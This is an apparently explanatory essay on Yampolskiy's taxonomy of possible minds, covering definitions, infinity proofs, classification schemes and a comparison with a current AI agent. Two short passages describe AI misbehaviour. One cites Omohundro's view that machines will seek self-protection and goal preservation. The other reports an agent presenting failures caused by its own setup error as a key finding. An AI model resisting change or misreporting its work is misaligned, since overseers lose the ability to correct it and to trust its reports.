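# Roman Yampolskiy's Taxonomy of the Space of Possible Minds

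## Where the paper came from and what it set out to do

The space of possible minds is the set of all minds that could exist. It includes the minds of people, octopuses and perhaps some current AI systems, along with an unknown number that have never existed and may never exist. Some writers call it mind design space.

Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works mainly on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm. He thinks people could not control an AI far more intelligent than themselves, and he opposes building one. In *The Space of Possible Mind Designs* (2015), he tries to describe the whole space of possible minds. He treats every mind as a program, argues that there are infinitely many of them, collects earlier ways of classifying them and proposes a new field to study them. He took the question from the philosopher Aaron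 Sloman, and the picture that goes with it from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI.

### Sloman's proposal

Sloman (1984), in *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, wanted researchers to record the similarities and differences between systems instead of trying to draw a single line between minds and everything else. People who wonder about other minds usually start with that line, asking whether a fish or a chess program has a mind. But animals and machines differ from one another in many respects at once. A system may share some abilities with people and lack others, and classifying it as "mind" or "not a mind" discards that information.

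He thought the space of possible minds contains many discontinuities, so he did not think a smooth scale should replace the line either. Two designs can differ by a whole component, as when one system keeps a record of its past and another does not, and there need not be a series of intermediate minds between them.

In *The Universe of Minds*, the first version of his paper, Yampolskiy (2014) identifies two levels of work in Sloman's proposal. The descriptive level is a survey of what different minds can do. The exploratory level is a search for the designs that would explain the survey's results, and here Sloman suggested thinking in terms of virtual machines. A virtual machine is a machine defined by software, such as a spreadsheet program, and the same one can run on very different hardware. If the survey found that some animals can plan a route they have never taken, for example, researchers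 at the exploratory level would ask what internal machinery makes this possible and which other designs would do the same job.

In papers from the 1990s, Sloman paired the space of designs with a "niche space" of requirements that a design might have to meet. Many architectures can succeed, each in its own niche, so comparing two of them usually means describing trade-offs rather than giving a plain yes or no.

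The phrase remained in use after the original paper. In his 2018 talk *The Space of Possible Minds*, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan credits it to Sloman and says the space includes the minds that have arisen on Earth, extraterrestrial minds, minds that evolution could have produced but never did, and every form of AI that people might build. Shanahan wanted to know how consciousness is distributed across this space.

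Yampolskiy describes his work as another step towards Sloman's goal, but he goes against Sloman's advice by drawing a line between minds and non-minds. He opens by defining a mind, roughly, as a program that shows intelligence once it has a body, physical or simulated. He needs a definition because nobody can count the members of a set without a rule for membership.

### Yudkowsky's map

In the chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, published in 2008 in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) asked readers to imagine a map of mind design space. A tiny circle in one corner contains all humans. It sits inside a larger but still tiny circle that contains all biological life. The rest of the map is minds-in-general. Yampolskiy quotes this passage and bases a diagram on it.

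The chart sits within the larger space of optimization processes. An optimization process searches a range of possibilities and tends to end up with those that do well by some standard. A person planning a journey is one example. Yudkowsky's example is natural selection. Mutations produce variants by chance, the variants that leave more offspring become more common, and after enough generations the result is an eye or a wing. Evolution does this without thinking ahead, so it belongs among the optimization processes but outside the region of minds. Intricate, functional design therefore does not prove that a mind produced it.

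Yudkowsky drew the map differently in a post of 25 June 2008, which appears under the *Mind Space* tag on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. Humans are again a dot. The region around the dot holds transhuman minds, which might be much smarter than people but which people would still recognize as persons of a sort. A wider region holds posthuman minds, meaning everything a transhuman might grow into. Beyond it are the remaining minds-in-general, including AIs too strange to count even as posthuman. The larger space of optimization processes again surrounds all of this, with the earliest form of natural selection (mutation, copying and death in a tidal pool) near the bottom.

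The dot and the outermost space are the same in both versions of the map, but what surrounds humanity differs. The chapter's middle ring places humans among their evolutionary relatives, while the post's middle rings show what humans might turn into. A cat therefore has an obvious place in the chapter's map but not in the post's, and one reader of the post asked where cats belong. Neither map has axes or a scale. Yudkowsky chose the size of the human dot by judging how alike people are, without measuring it.

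The boundary of the region of minds is equally vague. Yudkowsky suggested that AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power, arguably belongs among the powerful optimization processes that people would not recognize as minds. Another reader complained that the post gave no way of telling a mind from anything else. Human brains counted as minds and evolution did not, but AIXI could be classified either way.

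### The error the map was meant to correct

Anthropomorphism is the habit of expecting humanlike properties in things that are not human. Yudkowsky traces it to evolution, starting with an adaptation that needs ten genes working together. If half the population carries each gene, independently of the others, only (1/2)<sup>10</sup> of organisms, or one in 1,024, have the complete adaptation. Selection has little effect on an advantage that rare. Complex machinery can therefore only evolve piece by piece, with each new gene spreading once the genes it depends on are common. By the time the machinery is complete, nearly every member of the species has it, just as all robins have wings even though some have smoother feathers than others.

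He argues that the same is true of brains as of wings. People everywhere feel joy, anger and disgust, and show them with the same facial expressions. Because the only powerful intelligences our ancestors ever met were other humans, people came to predict others by imagining themselves in the other's place. This works when the two brains are alike. People who try it on a machine still make confident predictions, but they no longer have any reason to trust them.

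Yudkowsky's best evidence that the habit is unconscious is an experiment that Barrett and Keil published in 1996. Their subjects said firmly that God could be in many places and attend to many things at once. But when they retold or answered questions about stories, such as one in which God saves people from drowning, they described God as being in one place at a time and doing one thing after another. Another group heard the same stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer with sensors covering every square centimetre of the Earth. They humanized the computer too, though significantly less than the first group humanized God.

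People may keep making the mistake even after it is pointed out. Old science fiction magazines sometimes showed an insect-like alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress, as if the alien would share human tastes. Yudkowsky imagines an illustrator who, when challenged on this, replies that an advanced species would surely come to see that soft skin is nicer and would re-engineer itself to prefer it. The illustrator is still assuming that the alien has a human preference, now as its reason for changing itself.

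Yudkowsky makes a second argument to show how varied machines could be, since people's tendency to humanize them doesn't establish this. Evolution conserves parts once other parts depend on them. Many of the genes that lay out an embryo's body are the same in humans and fruit flies, and ATP synthase, a molecular machine found in living cells, is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria. AI designs don't inherit shared parts in this way, so Yudkowsky concludes that two of them might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia.

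A commenter on the 2008 post, which repeats the argument, accepted that the space is very large but rejected this argument for it, objecting that shared parts do not make the wholes alike. Every English text contains the word "the", yet *Hamlet* is not closer to an English restaurant menu than an English novel is to a Russian one. This is a good objection to the petunia comparison, but it does not refute the more modest point that a common ancestor gives people a reason to expect similarity among living things, and that they would need some other reason to expect it among machines.

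A later Arbital article, *Mind design space is wide*, compares the error to treating AIs as a foreign tribe and asking about its customs. The term "AI" covers everything on the map outside the dot that represents human minds, so the answer to most questions about AIs depends on the design. Yudkowsky used the same idea to warn against generalizing about all minds, and that warning became one of the main uses of the map in arguments about AI risk.

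### Three versions of one paper

Yampolskiy released *The Universe of Minds* as a preprint in October 2014. He then published it as *The Space of Possible Mind Designs* in the proceedings of the eighth conference on artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), held in Berlin in July 2015. The third version, *Taxonomies of Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2023), appeared that October in *Seeds of Science*, a journal for speculative and unconventional articles. Volunteer reviewers vote on the journal's manuscripts, and their useful comments are printed after the article.

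All three abstracts follow the same plan. Yampolskiy equates minds with software, derives some properties of the resulting space, reviews existing taxonomies and ends by proposing a new field. The work is conceptual, with no experiments or data, so its conclusions are only as good as the definitions and reasoning behind them.

### Intellectology

Yampolskiy calls the field intellectology. He introduces it alongside Galileo's observations of the sky, the discovery of the structure of DNA and Stephen Wolfram's work on simple computational rules, each of which, he says, opened up a new "universe" for study. He presents the universe of minds as the next one.

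Yampolskiy assigns the field some fairly concrete work. Intellectologists would classify the designs of intelligent agents and look for consistent ways to measure intelligence across them. They would try to find the minimum intelligence needed for general ability and the maximum that physics allows. They would study systems that improve their own design, and ask how far a less intelligent mind can understand a more intelligent one. They would also design new intelligences, which is why he makes AI a subfield of the general study of minds.

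Yampolskiy also raises theoretical questions. He asks how minds are distributed along the number line, since a program can be written as a number. He asks how probable different regions of the space are, and whether it has "attractors", regions towards which minds of different origins tend to move. He also asks how evolution, drives and design choices make some regions denser than others, and proposes treating intelligence as a computational resource alongside time and memory.

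Yampolskiy also expects the field to find that most possible minds are inhuman and that it would be dangerous to put them in charge of humanity. He makes this prediction before any work on the question it depends on, which is how probable the different regions of the space are. Those probabilities determine whether an inhuman mind is a likely outcome, and he lists them as an open problem.

The claim over AI has had little visible effect on AI research, and the clearest use of the name "intellectology" is in work that Yampolskiy co-wrote. In *High Performance Computing of Possible Minds*, Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2017) present intellectology as a new field and take up one small question in it, which is what activities a mind could carry out without getting bored. They call these activities "fun space" and ask how much of it different types of mind could reach. The question would matter in practice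 if people came to live much longer. Their main result is a distinction between two kinds of fun that humans can have in turning information into knowledge, one from novelty and one from the process itself.

Researchers have taken up Sloman's questions more widely than Yampolskiy's label. In *Mapping Intelligence*, Bhatnagar, Alexandrova and colleagues trace the wide view of AI back to Sloman and cite Yampolskiy's diagram as one of several figurative plots of the space. They see a trade-off between breadth and evidence. Figurative plots cover almost everything but aren't based on measurements. For contrast, they show a chart of how human children, chimpanzees and orangutans scored on tests of physical and social skills, which uses real results but covers only three groups of apes. To get both breadth and evidence, they propose an "atlas of intelligence", a shared collection that would combine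 an inventory of humans, animals, machines and groups with a catalogue of behavioural tests and their results. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Atlas of Intelligences* has since taken up the related aim of helping researchers navigate work on diverse intelligences across many disciplines, starting with a study of what potential users need.

The nearest thing to a finished map is *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026). It cites both Sloman and Yampolskiy when asking what kinds of cognition exist, but takes its own approach, starting from actual systems and leaving the definition of cognition broad. One of its three charts arranges living and engineered systems that mostly lack a nervous system, such as bacteria, slime moulds and small "xenobots" built from animal cells, by spatial, computational and developmental complexity. Positions on this chart are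 only relative, so the distance between two systems has no exact meaning. Another chart covers systems with neurons together with artificial agents, and the third covers pairings of humans with AI.

Some of their cases make it hard to say where a single cognitive system ends. A slime mould in a maze will find a short path between sources of food, but only because an experimenter's walls limit where it can grow, and Solé and colleagues credit the solution to the mould and the maze together. All three charts show clusters of real systems with large gaps between them. Solé and colleagues attribute the gaps to the accidents of evolution, physical constraints and the limits of present engineering. The gaps alone therefore don't show whether the missing designs cannot work or nobody has tried them yet.

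## Defining and counting minds

Yampolskiy defines a mind as "an instantiated intelligence with a knowledgebase about its environment". "Instantiated" means that something is running the intelligence, and the knowledge base is the information the mind holds, as distinct from its design. For "intelligence" he uses the AI researcher Shane Legg's definition, roughly the ability to achieve goals in many kinds of environment. He excludes anything that can't interact with its surroundings, so he doesn't count a rock as a mind, even if panpsychists are right that all matter has mind-like properties.

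Yampolskiy argues that every mind is a program. If materialism is true and minds are wholly physical, then software can accurately simulate human and animal minds. These simulations, called uploads, are programs, as AI systems are. He concludes that the space of minds is the set of programs that would show intelligence in a suitable body. Any program can be written as a string of 0s and 1s, which is also a whole number in binary, so every mind corresponds to a whole number.

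Yampolskiy at first requires a mind to be running, but by the end of the paper he counts any string that would be intelligent when run. He deals with the need for a body by assuming that a universal Turing machine, a simple idealized computer that can run any program, is available. The change in definition matters when he says that minds are theoretically immortal because the procedure that lists them could always produce them again. *Artificial Fun* (2016) repeats this claim. The number encoding a dead person's mind would still exist, but by his original definition the mind would not, since nothing is running it.

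### Who would reject the first step

A dualist, who thinks that minds are partly non-physical, would reject the first premise. A materialist could accept it and still object, because "minds are physical" does not imply "a computer can simulate minds". The missing premise is the physical Church–Turing thesis, which says that a Turing machine can compute anything that a physical system can. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues for the thesis from three claims: as far as anyone knows, quantum mechanics governs everything; a quantum computer can simulate any quantum system; and an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, although it may take exponentially longer. This is a good argument, but it rests on present physics, and Fox accepts that the final laws are not yet known.

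*Turing Machines cannot simulate the human mind* (2022) rejects the conclusion. It imagines a humanoid robot with a Turing machine for a brain and argues that the environments the robot might face are uncountable, meaning that even an endless list would leave some out. The argument allows an environment to contain any collection of objects from an infinite stock, including infinite collections. No person has ever faced an environment with infinitely many objects, so the thought experiment gives little reason to think that people can do something a program can't.

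Another problem comes from John Searle's 1980 Chinese room argument, which holds that a program could converse fluently in Chinese without understanding any of it. Someone who agrees could accept that accurate simulations of people are possible but deny that they are minds. Most of the paper's mathematics would still hold if "mind" were replaced with "intelligent program" throughout, but the result would no longer be a count of minds.

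Yampolskiy also says that each mind has a unique number. Each program has a unique number under a given way of coding programs as numbers, but different programs can do exactly the same thing. Fox cites the padding lemma, a standard result that if one program computes a function, infinitely many others compute it too. A mind therefore has one number or infinitely many, depending on whether two programs that always give the same answers are two minds or one.

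### Why there are infinitely many

Yampolskiy counts two minds with the same initial design as different if they have had different experiences. Identical twins, for example, grow from the same blueprint but have different minds because their experiences differ. He infers that two minds are different if one knows a single fact that the other doesn't.

Suppose a mind's favourite number is 7. Copying it and changing the 7 to 8 produces a second mind, and copying that one and changing the 8 to 9 produces a third. Any mind with favourite number N can be copied this way to produce one with favourite number N + 1, and because there is no largest whole number, the process never ends.

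The set is also countable, meaning that a single endless list can include all of its members. Every program is a finite string, and the strings can be listed with the shortest first: 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on. Every mind has a place in this list. Many strings aren't minds, but infinitely many are, by the favourite-number argument.

A second proof varies the design and keeps the knowledge base the same. Adding a one-nanosecond pause after every step of a mind's program makes one version, a two-nanosecond pause makes another, and so on. Yampolskiy counts each version as a different mind, although they can all solve the same problems. If a reply takes a trillion steps, the pauses add about 17 minutes in the first version and more than 31,000 years in a version with one-second pauses. He adds that a similar proof would work for bodies, by giving a mind more and more sensors or limbs.

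Fox imagines a version of ChatGPT that takes a year to answer each query, and suggests that people would consider it less intelligent because of the wait. Fox conjectures that intelligent programs must work within some time limit. If so, a mind given long enough pauses stops being a mind, and the second proof fails. The first proof is safer, since a mind could store a very long favourite number without slowing down the rest of its thinking.

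Both proofs concern abstract programs and do not show that infinitely many minds could physically exist. Larger numbers need more memory, and a computer with a fixed amount of memory can hold only finitely many different programs. Fox points out that even the Milky Way could not store an infinite amount of information. Yampolskiy himself says that a human mind has a finite number of possible states, so if M is human, it will eventually run out of room for new favourite numbers. When considering embodiment, he also suggests that the largest mind may be the one at the physical limits of computation. If minds correspond to whole numbers and one of them is the largest, there are only finitely many minds.

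The proofs that there are infinitely many minds don't show that those minds are varied. Every mind in the first proof could be a copy of the same human mind, differing only in its favourite number. Apart from the extra memory needed for the longest numbers, all of them would belong inside the dot that represents humanity on Yudkowsky's map. The proofs also don't show which minds are likely to occur.

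### Listing every mind

Yampolskiy next describes a procedure for generating all minds. It starts with a whole number (he suggests 42) and checks whether that number encodes a mind. If it does, the procedure adds it to a list. If not, the procedure discards it. It then moves on to the next number. He says every mind will eventually appear, although the procedure would have to start from the smallest number to guarantee this.

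The check is difficult because, by Rice's theorem, no general method can decide for every program whether its input-output behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the simple example that no method can decide for every program whether it adds one to any number.

To see why, suppose a method could always tell whether a program adds one to the number a user types in. For any program P, we could write a program Q that runs P and then adds one to the user's number. Q adds one only if P finishes, so applying the method to Q would reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work this out for every P. The same argument applies to minds, because if Q runs P and then behaves like some known mind, Q will show intelligence only if P finishes.

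Fox notes that Rice's theorem rules out only a method that works for every program, so people can still settle particular cases. The theorem also covers only what a program does, not how it does it. If a program has to be reasonably fast to count as intelligent, then intelligence depends on more than the program's inputs and outputs. In that case the theorem does not settle whether a general test exists, and Fox considers the question open.

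Yampolskiy's remedy is to put an arbitrary time limit on the check so that it always finishes. He does not discuss which minds this would exclude, but his second proof makes them easy to identify. Suppose the check waits one year for a first reply, and each mind with pauses needs a trillion steps to produce one. Only about the first 31,500 versions would answer in time. The check would reject the infinitely many others, although Yampolskiy has already counted them as minds. A longer limit would admit more versions but still reject infinitely many. He must therefore either accept an incomplete list or exclude arbitrarily slow minds, which would invalidate his second proof.

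A better remedy is to increase the time limit each round, running the first program for one second, then the first two for two seconds each, then the first three for three seconds each, and so on. Every program eventually gets as much time as it requires. Leonid Levin's search method, which Yampolskiy cites as the model for his procedure, divides running time among programs in a similar way. With a growing limit, however, nobody could ever rule out a program for producing no output, since it might only be slow. This version also assumes that some finite performance is enough to prove intelligence, although a program could answer a million questions well and then stop working. None of this affects the claim that minds are countable, because a set can be countable even if nobody can list it.

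### The smallest mind and the complexity of a design

Any collection of whole numbers has a smallest member, so if minds are numbers, there must be a smallest mind. Yampolskiy suggests that it might be a universal Turing machine, if such a machine is a type of mind. His example has four internal states, six symbols and 22 instructions.

A small universal Turing machine with a blank tape is a poor candidate for a mind. Small universal machines typically keep the program they are running on their tape, the strip of symbols that they read and write (Neary and Woods, 2011, *The complexity of small universal Turing machines*). With a blank tape, the machine has no program to run. It has no knowledge base and shows no intelligence, so it fails Yampolskiy's definition. Earlier in his paper, Yampolskiy instead treated universal Turing machines as the body in which a mind could run.

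Which universal program is smallest also depends on the kind of machine, and Neary and Woods warn that nobody can claim to have found the smallest without first specifying that kind. One machine needs 17 instructions, provided its tape starts with a pattern that repeats endlessly on one side. Another needs only five, but it works together with a second simple device. Yampolskiy's list orders machines by the size of the number that encodes them, not by their number of instructions, so a different encoding could put a different mind first. *What can we learn from universal Turing machines?* (2021) describes a machine with 23 instructions and shows that the length of its written description depends on the encoding.

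Yampolskiy prefers to compare designs by their Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. The number 10<sup>13</sup> has a short description because it follows a simple rule, while a string of 10,000 random digits almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. He calls a mind "elegant" if the string representing it has a much shorter compressed form, and "efficient" if that string is already the most economical representation of the mind.

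No program can calculate this measure for every string. Someone may find a short program that produces a string, but a shorter candidate may still be running, and there is no general way to tell whether it will finish. The result also depends on which universal machine runs the programs, although Legg notes in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that changing the machine shifts the figure by no more than a fixed amount, whatever the string.

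Yampolskiy specifies that the measure applies to a mind's design, not its abilities. Legg proved that a program able to learn to predict every sequence up to a certain complexity must be roughly that complex itself, so very general predictive ability requires a complex design. But a mind with a complex design need not be able to do much. Giving M a random favourite number a million digits long would enormously increase its complexity without making it any cleverer.

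### Minds beyond human understanding

Yampolskiy argues that people could never fully understand some minds, because a human mind has a finite number of possible states and some minds have far more. He appeals to the pigeonhole principle, under which at least two pigeons must share a hole if there are more pigeons than holes. If understanding a mind meant having a separate state for each of its states, a human mind would not have enough.

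Elsewhere in the paper, Yampolskiy uses a different definition of understanding, in which one mind understands another's function if it can predict the other's output with high accuracy. He does not test his argument against this definition, but a simple counter is enough to do so. A counter with a hundred decimal digits has 10<sup>100</sup> states, but it counts up by one and returns to zero after a hundred nines, so anyone who can see the display can predict what comes next.

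This counter is too small to refute the argument, because a brain has more states than that. Just 333 on/off switches have over 10<sup>100</sup> combinations, and a brain has tens of billions of neurons. But a larger counter can have more states than a brain. If a brain can store B bits, it has 2<sup>B</sup> possible states, while a counter with B decimal digits has 10<sup>B</sup>. Nobody could memorize the larger counter's display, but it is no harder to predict, because the last digit still goes up by one and the others stay the same unless it was a nine. A large number of states therefore doesn't prevent understanding in Yampolskiy's sense.

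Although a counter is not a mind, the argument depends only on the number of states a mind has, and M with a long enough favourite number would work just as well. Someone who understood M before the change would still understand it afterwards, except for one fact. Legg gives a mathematical counterpart, in which a program that always predicts 0 can learn to predict sequences of any complexity, provided they eventually become an endless run of 0s.

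Yampolskiy could reply that *full* understanding means keeping track of every internal state. The pigeonhole argument then works, but it applies equally to the large counter, so it shows a limit on human memory rather than anything specific to superior minds.

Another of Legg's results supports the conclusion better. For any predictor, Legg constructs a sequence that the predictor gets wrong at every step. The program that generates the sequence contains a copy of the predictor, runs the copy to get its next prediction, and outputs the opposite. If people are programs, as Yampolskiy assumes, then for each person there could be a system whose behavior that person always predicted wrongly. Because the system would do this by running a copy of the person, it would not need to be much more complex than the person, or any more intelligent.

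### Testing whether a copy is the same mind

If minds are programs, it should be possible to copy one and run it on different hardware. Yampolskiy proposes a test, based on the Turing test, of whether the copy is accurate. The original mind questions the copy by text, so that an unfamiliar body does not prejudice the result. Good questions are about things only the original would know, such as passwords, private preferences and recent dreams. In another version, a third party questions both minds and compares their answers. Yampolskiy warns against questions about the body, since a person and a robot might answer differently when asked if they are hungry.

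A bad copy could pass the test. Any session contains a limited number of questions, so a program that stored the right answers could pass without the original's ability to learn or reason. A copy that didn't rely on stored answers might still lack a skill that nobody thought to ask about. Two minds that differ only in their time delay would give identical answers at different speeds, so comparing only the answers would treat them as the same mind, although Yampolskiy counts them as different.

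The test could also fail a good copy. People forget their dreams, change their minds about what they like and misremember old passwords, so the original might not match its own earlier answers. Yampolskiy intends the test for the moment just after copying, before the copy learns anything new. But the first question already gives the two minds different memories, because the original remembers asking it and the copy remembers answering it. By the rule that one fact is enough to separate two minds, they are now different. At best, the answers are evidence that the two were the same when the test began.

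Yampolskiy suggests that the test could also check indirectly for consciousness, by showing that the two minds have similar experiences. Earlier in the paper, however, he says that consciousness seems to have no important effect on behaviour. If so, a conscious original and an unconscious copy could type identical answers.

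## Classifying a particular mind

A mind's position on Yampolskiy's numbered list describes it poorly, because two minds can be far apart on the list and still be almost the same, like M with a short favourite number and M with a very long one. To describe any mind, he classifies it by design, knowledge base and embodiment, and he adds several more features later in the paper.

### The features

A mind may be a copy of an earlier mind, as an upload is. It may also come from natural or artificial evolution, or from a designer who wanted particular properties. Yampolskiy also includes minds that arise by chance, such as a Boltzmann brain, a complete mind that forms when particles happen to fall into the right arrangement. This is extremely unlikely in any one place but could happen somewhere in a vast enough universe. He leaves open whether anyone could work out a mind's origin by studying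 its design or behaviour. This would be impossible in at least one case, because a chance fluctuation could match a living person's brain particle for particle, and no examination could then show which was which.

A mind's body may be physical or virtual, such as a character it controls in a simulated world. A mind may also exist inside another mind. If the whole universe were a mind, every other mind would be physically nested in it. If a powerful mind imagined a weaker one so precisely that the imagined mind could think, the nesting would be informational. Yampolskiy counts Nick Bostrom's suggestion that we live in a computer simulation as a case of nesting, although simulated people would be inside another mind only if the computer were a mind.

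Minds also differ in what they know at the start. Some begin with no knowledge and learn from their surroundings, some begin with a lot of general knowledge, and others with specialized knowledge of one or more subjects.

Ability is harder to classify, because no test of intelligence suits every kind of mind, and IQ tests are biased against anything non-human. Yampolskiy suggests borrowing from computational complexity theory, which groups problems by the time or memory they require. The class P contains problems, such as sorting a list of names, whose solving time grows fairly slowly with their size. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly. He also calls problems that require general intelligence "AI-complete", and counts humans among the minds that can solve them.

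These classes are too coarse to separate most minds of interest. For example, a person with enough paper and time could follow the standard method for sorting a list, and so could any computer. The classes also describe how the work grows with the size of a problem, so they can't be used to determine whether a particular mind can solve an ordinary problem in time.

A mind may have no ultimate goals, one goal, many goals of differing priority, or goals that change at random. If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so goals need to be listed separately. Yampolskiy also cites Steve Omohundro's argument that intelligent machines will want to acquire resources, protect themselves and preserve their goals. If he is right, these drives are of little use for classifying such machines, because all the machines would share them.

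A classification describes a mind at a particular time, because minds can change. Some can examine and improve their own design. Yampolskiy expects a self-improving mind to find many improvements early on and fewer in each later generation, and says it arguably becomes a different mind. Drunkenness, pain or lack of sleep can also produce a temporarily different mind.

Yampolskiy admits that the remaining properties, free will and consciousness, are poorly defined and that nobody has a definitive test for either. He speculates that they come in degrees and may increase with general intelligence. He also treats a system as having more free will the harder its behaviour is to predict. By this standard, a device that chose its actions by measuring radioactive decay would have more free will than a person with regular habits.

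A classification may need more than one entry for consciousness. Shanahan suggests dividing it into aspects that occur together in humans but might occur separately in AI. For example, a machine could be aware of its surroundings but feel no emotion and be unable to suffer.

### Earlier schemes

A true classification puts each mind in exactly one category. Some of the schemes Yampolskiy collects do this, but others are lists whose entries overlap.

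The AI researcher Ben Goertzel sorts minds mainly by embodiment. A singly embodied mind controls one physical or simulated system, a multiply embodied mind controls several, and a flexibly embodied mind controls a changing number. A mind can have only one of these three labels, but Goertzel's eight labels also include "quantum" and "classical", which concern the physics of the embodiment, and "mindplex", a group of cooperating units that are each a mind. A mindplex that ran on ordinary computers and controlled a changing number of robots would be labeled "mindplex", "classical" and "flexibly embodied" at once. Goertzel's list combines several classifications that would work better separately.

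J. Storrs Hall uses six labels to compare a developing AI with humans. A hypohuman AI is less capable than a person, an epihuman one slightly more capable and a hyperhuman one much more capable. A diahuman AI reaches the human level in some areas but lacks general intelligence. These four labels form a rough scale, while the other two describe differences in kind. A parahuman mind is similar but not identical to a human one, and an allohuman mind is as capable as a human but in different areas.

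Yampolskiy takes fifteen properties from Sloman's 1984 paper. One is a quantity, the complexity of a system's stored instructions. The other fourteen are contrasts, such as whether the system works serially or in parallel, whether it can delay a goal, and whether it has motives about its own motives, like a smoker who wants to stop wanting cigarettes. Classifying a system on every contrast gives its profile. If the contrasts were independent, there would be 2<sup>14</sup>, or 16,384, possible profiles, but there are fewer because some contrasts depend on others. For instance, a system without plans has neither a fixed plan nor a changing one.

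Patrick Roberts also profiles a mind by ten capacities, including the ability to learn from experience, give up its beliefs and recognize others of its kind. The entry for feeling, however, is only a remark that people imagine an equally intelligent machine would lack conscious experience. Yampolskiy leaves readers to decide how useful this scheme is.

Ivan Havel proposes a space with one axis for every conceivable ability. Some axes have a numerical scale, some only rank minds as weaker or stronger, and others record a yes or no. Every intelligence has exactly one point in this space, so the space is a true classification in principle, though nobody could list all the axes. It also covers only abilities, so a brain and a program that could do the same things would share a point.

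The longest list is Kevin Kelly's, in *A Taxonomy of Minds*, a post on his blog The Technium. Its 29 entries range from a very fast human mind to a vast one that communicates faster than light. Kelly warns that the entries are in no order, may contradict each other and mix examples with classes. A cyborg that could edit its own source code and look up every known fact would belong under at least three entries. His one organizing principle is that no mind can be best at everything, so kinds of mind will differ in what they give up.

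| Scheme | What it sorts on | Form | Places for each mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel | Mostly embodiment | Eight labels | Often several |
| Hall | Ability relative to humans | Six labels | Several, if ability is uneven |
| Sloman | Structure and control | Fourteen contrasts and one quantity | One profile |
| Roberts | Capacities | Ten entries | One profile, apart from "feel" |
| Havel | Abilities | One axis per ability | One point |
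| Kelly | No single feature | 29 entries | Often several |

### A person, an upload and an AI agent

The next table applies Yampolskiy's features to a living person, an upload of that person, and an AI agent of late 2026. The agent is built around a large language model, a program trained first to predict text and then to carry out tasks. Nobody has uploaded a person yet, so the upload column is hypothetical.

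| Feature | Person | Upload | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Evolution | Copying | A mixture of design, training and human text |
| Embodiment | One biological body | A robot or simulated body | Computers and software tools |
| Nesting | None known | None, unless its computer is a mind | None, unless its computer is a mind |
| Initial knowledge | Very little | Everything the person knew | None before training, broad afterwards |
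| Ability | General | General, perhaps faster | Broad but very uneven |
| Goals | Many, with changing priorities | The same as the person's at first | Trained tendencies, plus the current task |
| Self-improvement | Learns, but cannot redesign its brain | Could edit its own program in principle | Writes software, but its own model usually stays fixed as it works |
| Free will | In dispute | In dispute | In dispute |
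| Consciousness | Yes | In dispute | In dispute |

Three of the four origins partly fit the agent. Engineers design the model's structure and training method. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps and keeps the changes that improve its performance. This resembles evolution in that nobody chooses the resulting mechanisms. Because the model learns from human writing, it picks up knowledge and habits of expression from many people, although it is not a copy of any one of them.

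In *The Landscape of Possible Intelligences*, published on The Technium, Kelly distinguishes a mind that can design a greater mind from one that can only create a platform on which a greater mind emerges. Engineers produce current models in roughly the second way, whether or not those models count as greater minds.

The word "origin" causes part of the difficulty because it covers both where a design came from and how a particular mind came to exist. The upload has an evolved design, but it exists because someone copied a brain. Each running instance of the agent exists because a computer loaded a copy of the same weights. Separating the two questions gives clear answers for the person and the upload, and leaves only the agent's design as a mixed case.

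The agent's embodiment depends on what counts as part of the agent. OpenAI says its model GPT-6 Astra can fill in online forms, install and test software, and troubleshoot problems it sees on a screen. The computer it uses could be its body, or a tool like a person's laptop.

The same uncertainty affects measurements of ability. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing an AI system as a whole, including its built-in tools, because the parts are becoming harder to separate. They accept the awkward consequence that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on the software around it, as if a calculator made a person more intelligent.

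Both artificial minds are hard to classify by initial knowledge. The upload starts with one person's memories, which are neither general knowledge nor expertise in a subject, so it fits none of the three classes. The agent's class depends on when its existence begins. It starts out knowing nothing if training is its education, but with a lot of general knowledge if training is part of its manufacture.

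The agent's ability is too uneven for Hall's scale. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics, which almost no one could do. In the same month, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested Fable 5.2 and five other models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

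In an earlier round of the tests, reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the leading models met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. They did better at well-defined jobs such as coding than at jobs that needed judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then treated these failures as a key finding about the models. But Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the tests because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try.

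Even the ranking of two models can depend on the subject. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1 at 167.

On Hall's scale, the physics results suggest "hyperhuman" and the office work suggests something lower. Epoch compares the model with its own skilled staff, so a model that falls short may be no worse than an average person. "Diahuman" is probably the nearest label, but its definition doesn't allow for areas where a system surpasses people. The business professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", which describes the unevenness without placing the model on a scale.

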